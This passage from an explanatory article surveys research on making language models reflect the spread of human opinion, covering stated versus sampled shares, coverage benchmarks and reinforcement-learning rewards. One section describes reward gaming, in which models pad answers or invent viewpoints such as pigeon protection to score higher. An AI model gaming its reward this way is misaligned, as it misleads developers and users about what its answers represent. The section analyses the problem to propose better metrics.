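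A system called Opt-ICL came first in both. It showed a language model as many of an annotator's earlier labels as would fit in the prompt, had the model predict her next one, and combined the predictions for all annotators into shares. The earlier labels helped a great deal, while demographic details such as age and gender made almost no difference. The second- and third-placed teams also built their shares from individual predictions.

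On irony, the largest dataset, Opt-ICL's predicted shares were off by about 21 points on average. A baseline that predicted the most common split for every item was off by 26. Some of that error comes from the panels averaging only about five people, so even a perfect estimate of the population's view would score badly.

Every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data. A company could use Opt-ICL's approach to guess how its own ten labelers would vote on a new question. The competition doesn't show whether the approach would work for people who are absent from the training data, such as most of the city's residents.

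### Training replies to divide as people do

Opt-ICL's first training stage comes from *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025), which collected more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including survey answers, ratings of chatbots and random numbers. Each training sequence starts with a description of the task, usually followed by many answers in random order, often all from one person. The model learns to predict the answers but not the description or the questions. When it predicts the first answer, it has seen only the description, so it does best by matching its probabilities to the distribution of people's answers. With later answers, it learns to adjust to the person whose answers it has just read.

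Sorensen and colleagues used Spectrum Tuning to train base models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, then tested them on seven new datasets. The trained models' probabilities were closer to the target shares than the base models' in 10 of the 21 comparisons, about equally close in 10 and further away in one. The companies' chat versions were further from the targets than the base models in 20 of the 21. On survey questions from many countries, for example, Gemma's divergence from the target shares was 0.094 for the base model, 0.077 after Spectrum Tuning and 0.270 for the chat version.

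The base models were hard to beat at estimating the share of people who give each answer, but they gave only about half of their probability to valid answers, compared with over 90 percent after Spectrum Tuning. However, the tuned models generally did worse than the chat versions on tests of general ability, so a developer can't simply replace a chat model with a tuned one. In the competition, the extra training improved Opt-ICL's results only on irony.

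Reinforcement learning can also correct the shares, but it needs a reward for each reply, and a single yes to the car question is neither right nor wrong. Only the proportion of yes replies can be wrong. A common algorithm samples a group of replies to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every reply gets the same score for the group's overall split, none is above average and the model learns nothing. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, solve this by giving each reply a reward of

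2 × (target share of its answer − share of that answer among the other replies)

Suppose the target is 60% "yes" and 40% "no", and the model produces nine "yes" replies and one "no". Each "yes" gets 2 × (0.6 − 8/9), or about −0.58, and the "no" gets 2 × (0.4 − 0), or 0.8. Training then makes the model more likely to answer "no".

*Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar reward for each demographic group. If 15 percent of drivers support the ban but the model says yes in 40 percent of its replies when simulating drivers, each yes earns −0.25 and each no earns 0.25. The model also earns a point for matching the individual's answer. That point alone would push the model toward the majority answer. If 60 percent of people say yes, always saying yes is right 60 percent of the time, while saying yes in 60 percent of replies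 is right only 52 percent of the time.

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on American survey answers with and without a reward for matching groups. The reward lowered the divergence from people's answers by 34.5 percent on training questions and 14.6 percent on new ones, with almost no change in accuracy. But a baseline that ignored demographics and gave every group the overall split did better still, with a divergence of 0.007 on the training questions, against 0.068 for the model trained with the reward. Most groups' answers are close to the overall split, so this baseline scores well despite showing no differences between groups. A developer who cares whether drivers and other residents differ has to measure that difference separately.

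Some of the mismatch between a model's answers and people's comes from how sharp the model's probabilities are. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) fine-tuned a very small Llama model on survey shares and reduced its average distance from people's answers on new questions from 0.22 to 0.13. Choosing a better temperature, without any training, reduced it to 0.17. Training can also have side effects. The model lost some of its creative ability when Jo trained it on answers from the game show *Family Feud*.

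### Stated and sampled shares

You can get a split of opinion from a model by asking it for percentages, or by asking the question many times and counting the answers. The two methods can give very different results. Arabi and colleagues described a coin with a 0.5 percent chance of heads to a small Qwen model. Models like this can usually state such a distribution correctly, but this one gave heads a probability of 67.8 percent when it had to simulate a flip. Their training reduced this to 4.1 percent, still about eight times the correct figure.

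Ni and colleagues found that stated shares were closer than sampled shares to annotators' votes in 92.5 percent of comparisons on random items and 98.3 percent on items with close votes. However, the test favored stated shares because the researchers got the sampled ones by asking for the label that annotators were most likely to choose. A model that correctly predicts a 60–40 vote for yes should then answer yes every time, which would make the sampled share 100 percent.

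*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) makes a fairer comparison. Models answered 59 survey questions about economics as if they were participants, and another model sorted the answers into the survey's categories. The researchers also asked each model to state directly the share of participants who chose each option. The table shows the average percentage of responses that would have to move to another option to match the survey.

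| Model | Stated shares | Sampled shares |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 23.6% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3 14B, chat | 21.3% | 45.8% |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 27.8% | 24.8% |
| Olmo 3 7B, chat | 28.5% | 37.2% |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 22.3% | 27.4% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, chat | 18.5% | 42.7% |

Turning a base model into a chat model made its sampled answers much less like the public's, even though the researchers raised the temperature to 1.5 for the chat versions, but the change made stated shares more accurate for two of the three models. Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger chat model, had the lowest error for stated shares, at 14.2 percent. Several of the smaller models did hardly better than the 27.1 percent error that would result from giving every option an equal share.

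On the car question, a model might correctly state that 60 percent of residents support the ban and still answer yes 98 times out of 100, because reinforcement learning favored the yes. Its stated share would be useful to a resident, but a researcher who used its replies to simulate residents would conclude that almost nobody opposes the ban. Conversely, a model fine-tuned on the ten labelers' answers might say yes in 60 percent of its replies but state that 85 percent of people support the ban, because none of its training examples mentioned a percentage. The smaller Olmo base model is a mild real example, with a lower error for sampled shares than for stated ones.

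The two methods can even produce different top answers. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared the percentages that three models stated with the probabilities they gave to each option when answering. The top option differed on 37 percent of questions from the World Values Survey. The stated percentages were closer to people's answers overall because they were more evenly spread, as people's answers are, but they were no better at identifying the most common answer.

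A model can look better informed than it is when people's answers are spread evenly across the options. When Liu and colleagues didn't specify a country, the percentages an Olmo model gave were closer to Mongolia's answers than to those of all but one of the other 65 countries and regions, although the model had read almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers happened to be spread almost evenly. An auditor can guard against this by checking whether a model's percentages are more accurate than an even split, and by including questions on which opinion is lopsided.

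A model can also score poorly because the survey is out of date. Grief-Albert and colleagues used answers from 2019, while the models were trained on text from as late as 2024 or 2025. If opinion changed in between, a model that described current views accurately would have lost points.

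## Training a model to set out the range of views

A model can describe the arguments about a car ban without data on how many residents accept each one. It still needs data on which positions residents hold, including the less common ones, and its developer needs a way to check that an answer includes them all.

### Measuring coverage

A model's stock paragraph saying that a question is debated usually gives two sides, but people often hold more than two views. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how many of people's actual viewpoints a model's answer represents. They recruited 1,208 people who resembled the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and party. Of the 60 questions, 15 were about politics and 45 were about values and everyday life, such as whether piracy is theft. Each participant took three questions and, for each, wrote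 a short statement of their own view, rated from 1 to 5 how well eight models' answers represented it, and voted on at least ten statements by other participants.

The researchers used the votes to sort people into groups that tended to agree with the same statements, and counted each group as one viewpoint. An answer covers a viewpoint if the group's average rating of it is at least 4. Then

coverage = viewpoints covered / all viewpoints

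A weighted version adds up the shares of participants in the covered groups. In this invented example for the car question, residents fall into four groups, and the last three columns show each group's average rating of a reply.

| Group's view | Share of residents | Plain yes | Air against shops | All four views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 45% | 4.6 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| Ban with exemptions | 15% | 3.2 | 2.9 | 4.2 |
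| No ban, to protect shops | 25% | 1.3 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| No ban, because some people cannot walk far | 15% | 1.2 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| **Coverage** | | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| **Weighted coverage** | | 0.45 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

The reply that weighs clean air against the shops' trade misses half of the viewpoints, even though it looks balanced. Its weighted coverage also depends heavily on the cutoff, and would have dropped from 0.70 to 0.25 if supporters of a full ban had rated the reply 3.9 instead of 4.0.

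In the real study, average coverage, adjusted for the difficulty of the questions, ranged from 0.350 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.417 for DeepSeek V3. On gun control, seven of the eight models covered none of the six viewpoints. Even if a viewpoint counted as covered when any of the eight models represented it, coverage would reach only 0.687. The average weighted score was 0.48, and every model except DeepSeek V3 scored lower than an imaginary one that satisfied only the largest group on each question. (All eight models are old by now.)

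These scores probably make the models look worse than they are. Only about 60 people answered each question, and the method sometimes split them into very small groups. It found 19 viewpoints on firing government workers, and one of the six viewpoints on universal basic income belonged to a single person. An answer that omits that person's view loses as much unweighted coverage as one that omits the majority's. The groups do reflect real differences, since people approved 85 percent of the statements from their own group and 49 percent of those from other groups, but the second figure also shows how much the viewpoints overlap.

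The best model also depended on the subject. OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest coverage on the political questions but the second lowest on the others. DeepSeek V3 had the lowest coverage on the political questions and the highest on the others.

Covering many viewpoints isn't the same as seeming neutral. Among seven models that an earlier study had rated for political slant, those with higher coverage tended to seem more slanted (a correlation of −0.41). With only seven models, a correlation at least that strong would appear by chance more than a third of the time. The distinction still makes sense, because a bland centrist answer can seem fair to both parties without giving anyone's reasons.

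Surveying 1,208 people for every new version of a model would be slow and expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict each participant's rating from their written view and their ratings of other answers. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human results. But they replaced only one model's human ratings with predictions at a time and kept the human ratings of the other seven, which makes a high correlation much easier to reach. Ranking all eight models by their predicted scores gives a correlation of only about 0.26 with the human ranking, largely because the predictions put Claude 3.7 Sonnet first and people put it seventh. A developer could use such predictions to discard clearly bad versions, but should have people judge the rest.

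A model can also mention every relevant topic and still leave out viewpoints. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compared model-written reviews with human ones. When prompted with different personas, Gemini 2.5 covered 98 percent of the aspects that human reviewers discussed, but all the models covered the reviewers' perspectives much less well. An answer on the car ban could mention air quality, shops and access without saying that some residents want a ban with exemptions.

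### Rewarding coverage

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) used coverage as a training reward in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*. They wanted a model to set out several views without being asked.

Fu and colleagues took their reference viewpoints from ValuePrism, a dataset of about 31,000 social situations. A language model wrote the viewpoints and people reviewed them. More than half of the situations had viewpoints that repeated each other, so the researchers used one model to flag similar pairs and another to vote on whether to remove one of the two. They then dropped situations with only one or two viewpoints left. For those with three or four, a model wrote more viewpoints, which people checked and edited, so that every remaining situation had at least five.

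Next, they fine-tuned each model on 16,000 example answers, each with two parts. One part lists the viewpoints in a fixed form ("In the perspective of," then a name and an explanation), and the other summarizes them in ordinary prose for the user.

To score an answer during reinforcement learning, a small network measures how similar in meaning each listed viewpoint is to each reference viewpoint. A pair counts as a match only if each is the other's closest counterpart and their similarity passes a threshold. The program then removes both from consideration and looks for the next pair. Without this rule, three sentences about struggling shops could all match the same reference. The reward has three parts:

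- up to 1.5 points for coverage, the share of reference viewpoints that the answer matches
- up to 0.3 points for uniqueness, the share of listed viewpoints that differ from one another
- up to 0.2 points for following the format

Suppose the car question has five reference viewpoints. The model lists six, of which four match a reference and two are near-duplicates. Coverage is 4/5 and uniqueness is 5/6, which would earn 1.2 + 0.25 = 1.45 points if the points rose in proportion. (The actual reward rises in steps.)

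Fu and colleagues trained four small models and tested them on new situations. Another model estimated, from 0 to 100, how strongly each answer implied the reference viewpoints. They also ran an adjusted version of Poole-Dayan and colleagues' benchmark with a Gemini model as the judge, so those scores aren't comparable with the original ones. The table compares the trained models with untrained ones explicitly prompted for several perspectives.

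| Model | Reference viewpoints, asked | Reference viewpoints, trained | Adjusted benchmark, asked | Adjusted benchmark, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 24.1 | 43.9 | 0.295 | 0.342 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27.2 | 46.7 | 0.326 | 0.359 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 21.2 | 45.6 | 0.394 | 0.424 |
| Qwen3 8B | 27.3 | 47.2 | 0.337 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.2 | – | 0.441 | – |

Training helped every model. On the reference viewpoints, all four trained models beat both the far larger GPT-5.4 and a system that combined several specialized models (39.2). But the test came from the same dataset they were trained on, so they had learned its phrasing and its criteria for what counts as a viewpoint. On the benchmark, which uses other questions, the gains were much smaller and GPT-5.4 scored higher than all four.

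The training data may also encourage false balance. Every situation in it had at least five viewpoints, so it included no questions with only one reasonable answer. Developers using this method would need to add such questions, or the model might present several views on settled matters, such as whether the Earth is flat.

### How a model can game the reward

A model can raise its coverage by writing more. When Fu and colleagues removed the uniqueness reward, answers kept getting longer during training, while coverage stayed about the same (53.9 on situations with five viewpoints, against 54.6 with the reward). With the reward, length leveled off. When uniqueness counted as much as coverage, the coverage score fell to 43.7.

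The uniqueness reward doesn't stop a model from inventing viewpoints, since an invented viewpoint can be perfectly unique. Suppose the model lists all five reference viewpoints on the car ban and adds five that no resident holds, such as banning cars to protect the center's pigeons. It still gets full marks for coverage and uniqueness. Wu and Bodhwani therefore argue that developers should measure coverage together with validity:

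validity = supported viewpoints in the answer / all viewpoints in the answer

The padded list has a coverage of 1.0 but a validity of 0.5. A reward that included validity would penalize invented views, but it would also penalize real views that the reference list missed. The reference list therefore needs to come from many people, and someone should check unmatched views before treating them as inventions.

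Another problem with matching by similarity is that a weak version of an argument can match as well as a strong one. "Some people dislike walking" is close in wording to the case for residents who cannot walk far, but those residents would not feel well represented by it. Poole-Dayan and colleagues' ratings come from people who hold the view, so they can reveal this problem.

The range of views a model covers can also depend on what the user reveals. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compared models' answers with claims from real discussions and found that models covered fewer of those claims once a user's own belief was known. A developer should therefore test the car question with and without an opening such as "I think the ban is a terrible idea."

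### Mentioning a view and acting on it

A model may cover every viewpoint and still make the same recommendation every time. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 50 medical dilemmas, each with two reasonable options. In one, a doctor must decide whether to discharge a psychiatric patient or hold them involuntarily, which may prevent harm but overrides their wishes. The researchers asked 12 models for a recommendation ten times per case at temperature 1, and 25 American physicians answered each case once.

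The models' explanations covered both sides well. Their mean score for coverage, the share of the values favoring each option that an explanation mentions, averaged over the two options, was 0.86. A similar score for emphasis, based on how many sentences discuss each value, was lower, at 0.61. Chandak and colleagues suggest that models may give more space to the values behind the option they choose, but the emphasis score averages the two options, so it can't show which one got less.

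In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option won more than 70 percent of the physicians' votes. But in 82 percent of cases, a typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten when asked repeatedly, and it was no less consistent on the cases that divided physicians most. The prompt told models to choose, but when the researchers removed that instruction, about 99 percent of responses still recommended one of the options.

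Consistency isn't necessarily a fault, since a physician might also give the same answer ten times. The study asked each physician only once. But patients can see another physician, who may weigh things differently, while a widely used model would apply the same weighting to every patient. For four of the models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, the researchers estimated that respect for the patient's wishes accounted for 6 to 13 percent of the weight in their decisions, compared with 44 percent for the physicians as a group.

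The recommendations did depend on the content of a case. Rewording the sentences about values changed fewer than 9 percent of recommendations in three models, while reversing the values changed 23 percent. A developer can use the same kind of test on the car question. If a model mentions people who cannot walk far but recommends a full ban whether those people make up 1 percent or 30 percent of residents, the mention probably has little effect on its conclusion.

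The model also shouldn't pick a recommendation at random to match the split among residents. It could instead say what its conclusion depends on: "A ban with exemptions is the better choice if access matters most to you, and a full ban is better if clean air does." The user can then see how the disagreement affects the decision. Coverage scores can't distinguish this answer from one that lists the same views and then ignores them, so a developer has to test conclusions separately. Radharapu and colleagues found that models write balanced answers but take sides as judges, which is another reason to test conclusions separately.

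### Which themes training enlarges or drops

A coverage score doesn't show whether models tend to leave out the same views. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) looked for shared omissions in answers about climate change. Across eight families of open models, they compared each base model with its post-trained versions, which had gone through fine-tuning and the later stages of training. They asked the models for the best or most promising solution in 64 wordings, sampled 50 answers to each, and sorted the solutions into 48 topics.

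Post-training made renewable energy much more prominent, while social and political approaches, alternative economic systems and nuclear energy became less common. The paper describes renewable energy as about 45 times more likely to appear in the large post-trained models than in the small base models, but that figure is a ratio of odds. If a base model mentioned renewables in 10 percent of its answers, multiplying the odds by 45 would raise this to about 83 percent, or roughly eight times as often.

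On questions about poverty and homelessness, post-training shifted answers toward retraining workers and universal basic income and away from reforms of landlordship and pensions. The pattern varied by model. Four newer commercial models mentioned nuclear power much more often than the older post-trained ones, but mentioned political and economic change even less often. Asking them to brainstorm first helped only a little. ClimateGPT, a model specialized in climate questions, stayed closest to the base models' range of topics.

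The prompts asked for a single best solution, often in one sentence, so Peter and colleagues mainly measured which theme a model names first. A model that names only renewables in one sentence might cover taxes, nuclear power and political reform in five paragraphs. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* supports this more favorable reading. It attributes much of the apparent loss of variety to the removal of irrelevant or unhelpful content, and to longer answers that combine points a base model would spread over several answers. A base model's answers aren't a sample of public opinion, so a theme that shrinks after training isn't necessarily one that people care about.

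Some missing views may be harder to explain by the length of an answer. *POW* (2025) used writing tasks to draw out models' political positions indirectly, and found that most models rarely expressed views from the authoritarian left or the liberal right. A developer could look for similar gaps on the car question by listing the themes in residents' comments and counting how often each appears in a few hundred of the model's full-length answers.

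### What readers make of it

There is little evidence on whether a range-of-views answer serves readers better than a single answer. The closest experiment is *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), in which 83 people prepared for an online discussion by talking with a chatbot that presented both sides, always opposed them or always agreed with them. People trusted the opposing chatbot less, but those who had used it changed their opinions most in the discussion that followed. Those who had used the agreeing chatbot used more agreeable language with their human partner. But the one-sided chatbots adapted to each person's opinion, so the experiment doesn't show how people react to a model that gives everyone the same recommendation.

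In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), participants read a balanced text about data privacy, either in its original form or after a chain of about a hundred retellings by AI models. They rated the original 5.90 and the retold version 4.85 for presenting multiple perspectives fairly, and they rated their own understanding 4.71 for the original and 3.39 for the retold version. Readers of the two versions were equally likely to think that the issue had a correct answer. Repeated retelling can also remove detail and clarity, so the loss of balance may not have caused the drop in understanding.

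Talking with a model about policy doesn't seem to bring political opponents closer together. *DeliberationBench* (2026) analyzed 4,088 conversations, after which about 44 percent of participants said their views had changed. The gap between Democrats and Republicans hardly moved (+0.03), although it had shrunk by 0.31 in earlier events where people deliberated with one another. The study did not compare balanced answers with one-sided ones.

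Readers may like variety in some settings and distrust it in others. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) cites research in which users preferred search results grouped by viewpoint to a list ranked by relevance. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025), people who saw ten responses to a factual question checked them against one another, and one participant said disagreement among the responses would lower their trust. That reaction is sensible for a question of fact, but an answer to the car question should make clear that the disagreement is among residents.

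A direct test would randomly assign residents to read a plain yes, the stock paragraph or an answer with all four views, then ask how much they trusted it and how satisfied they were. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) offers a partial template, because some participants saw only an explanation of why an answer was right and others also saw why it might be wrong. The AI was right on half of the study's questions, which lets researchers separate deserved trust from misplaced trust. The car question has no answer key, so researchers would need to measure understanding instead. They could ask each reader to write the best case for the side she opposes, and have people on that side judge whether she got it right.
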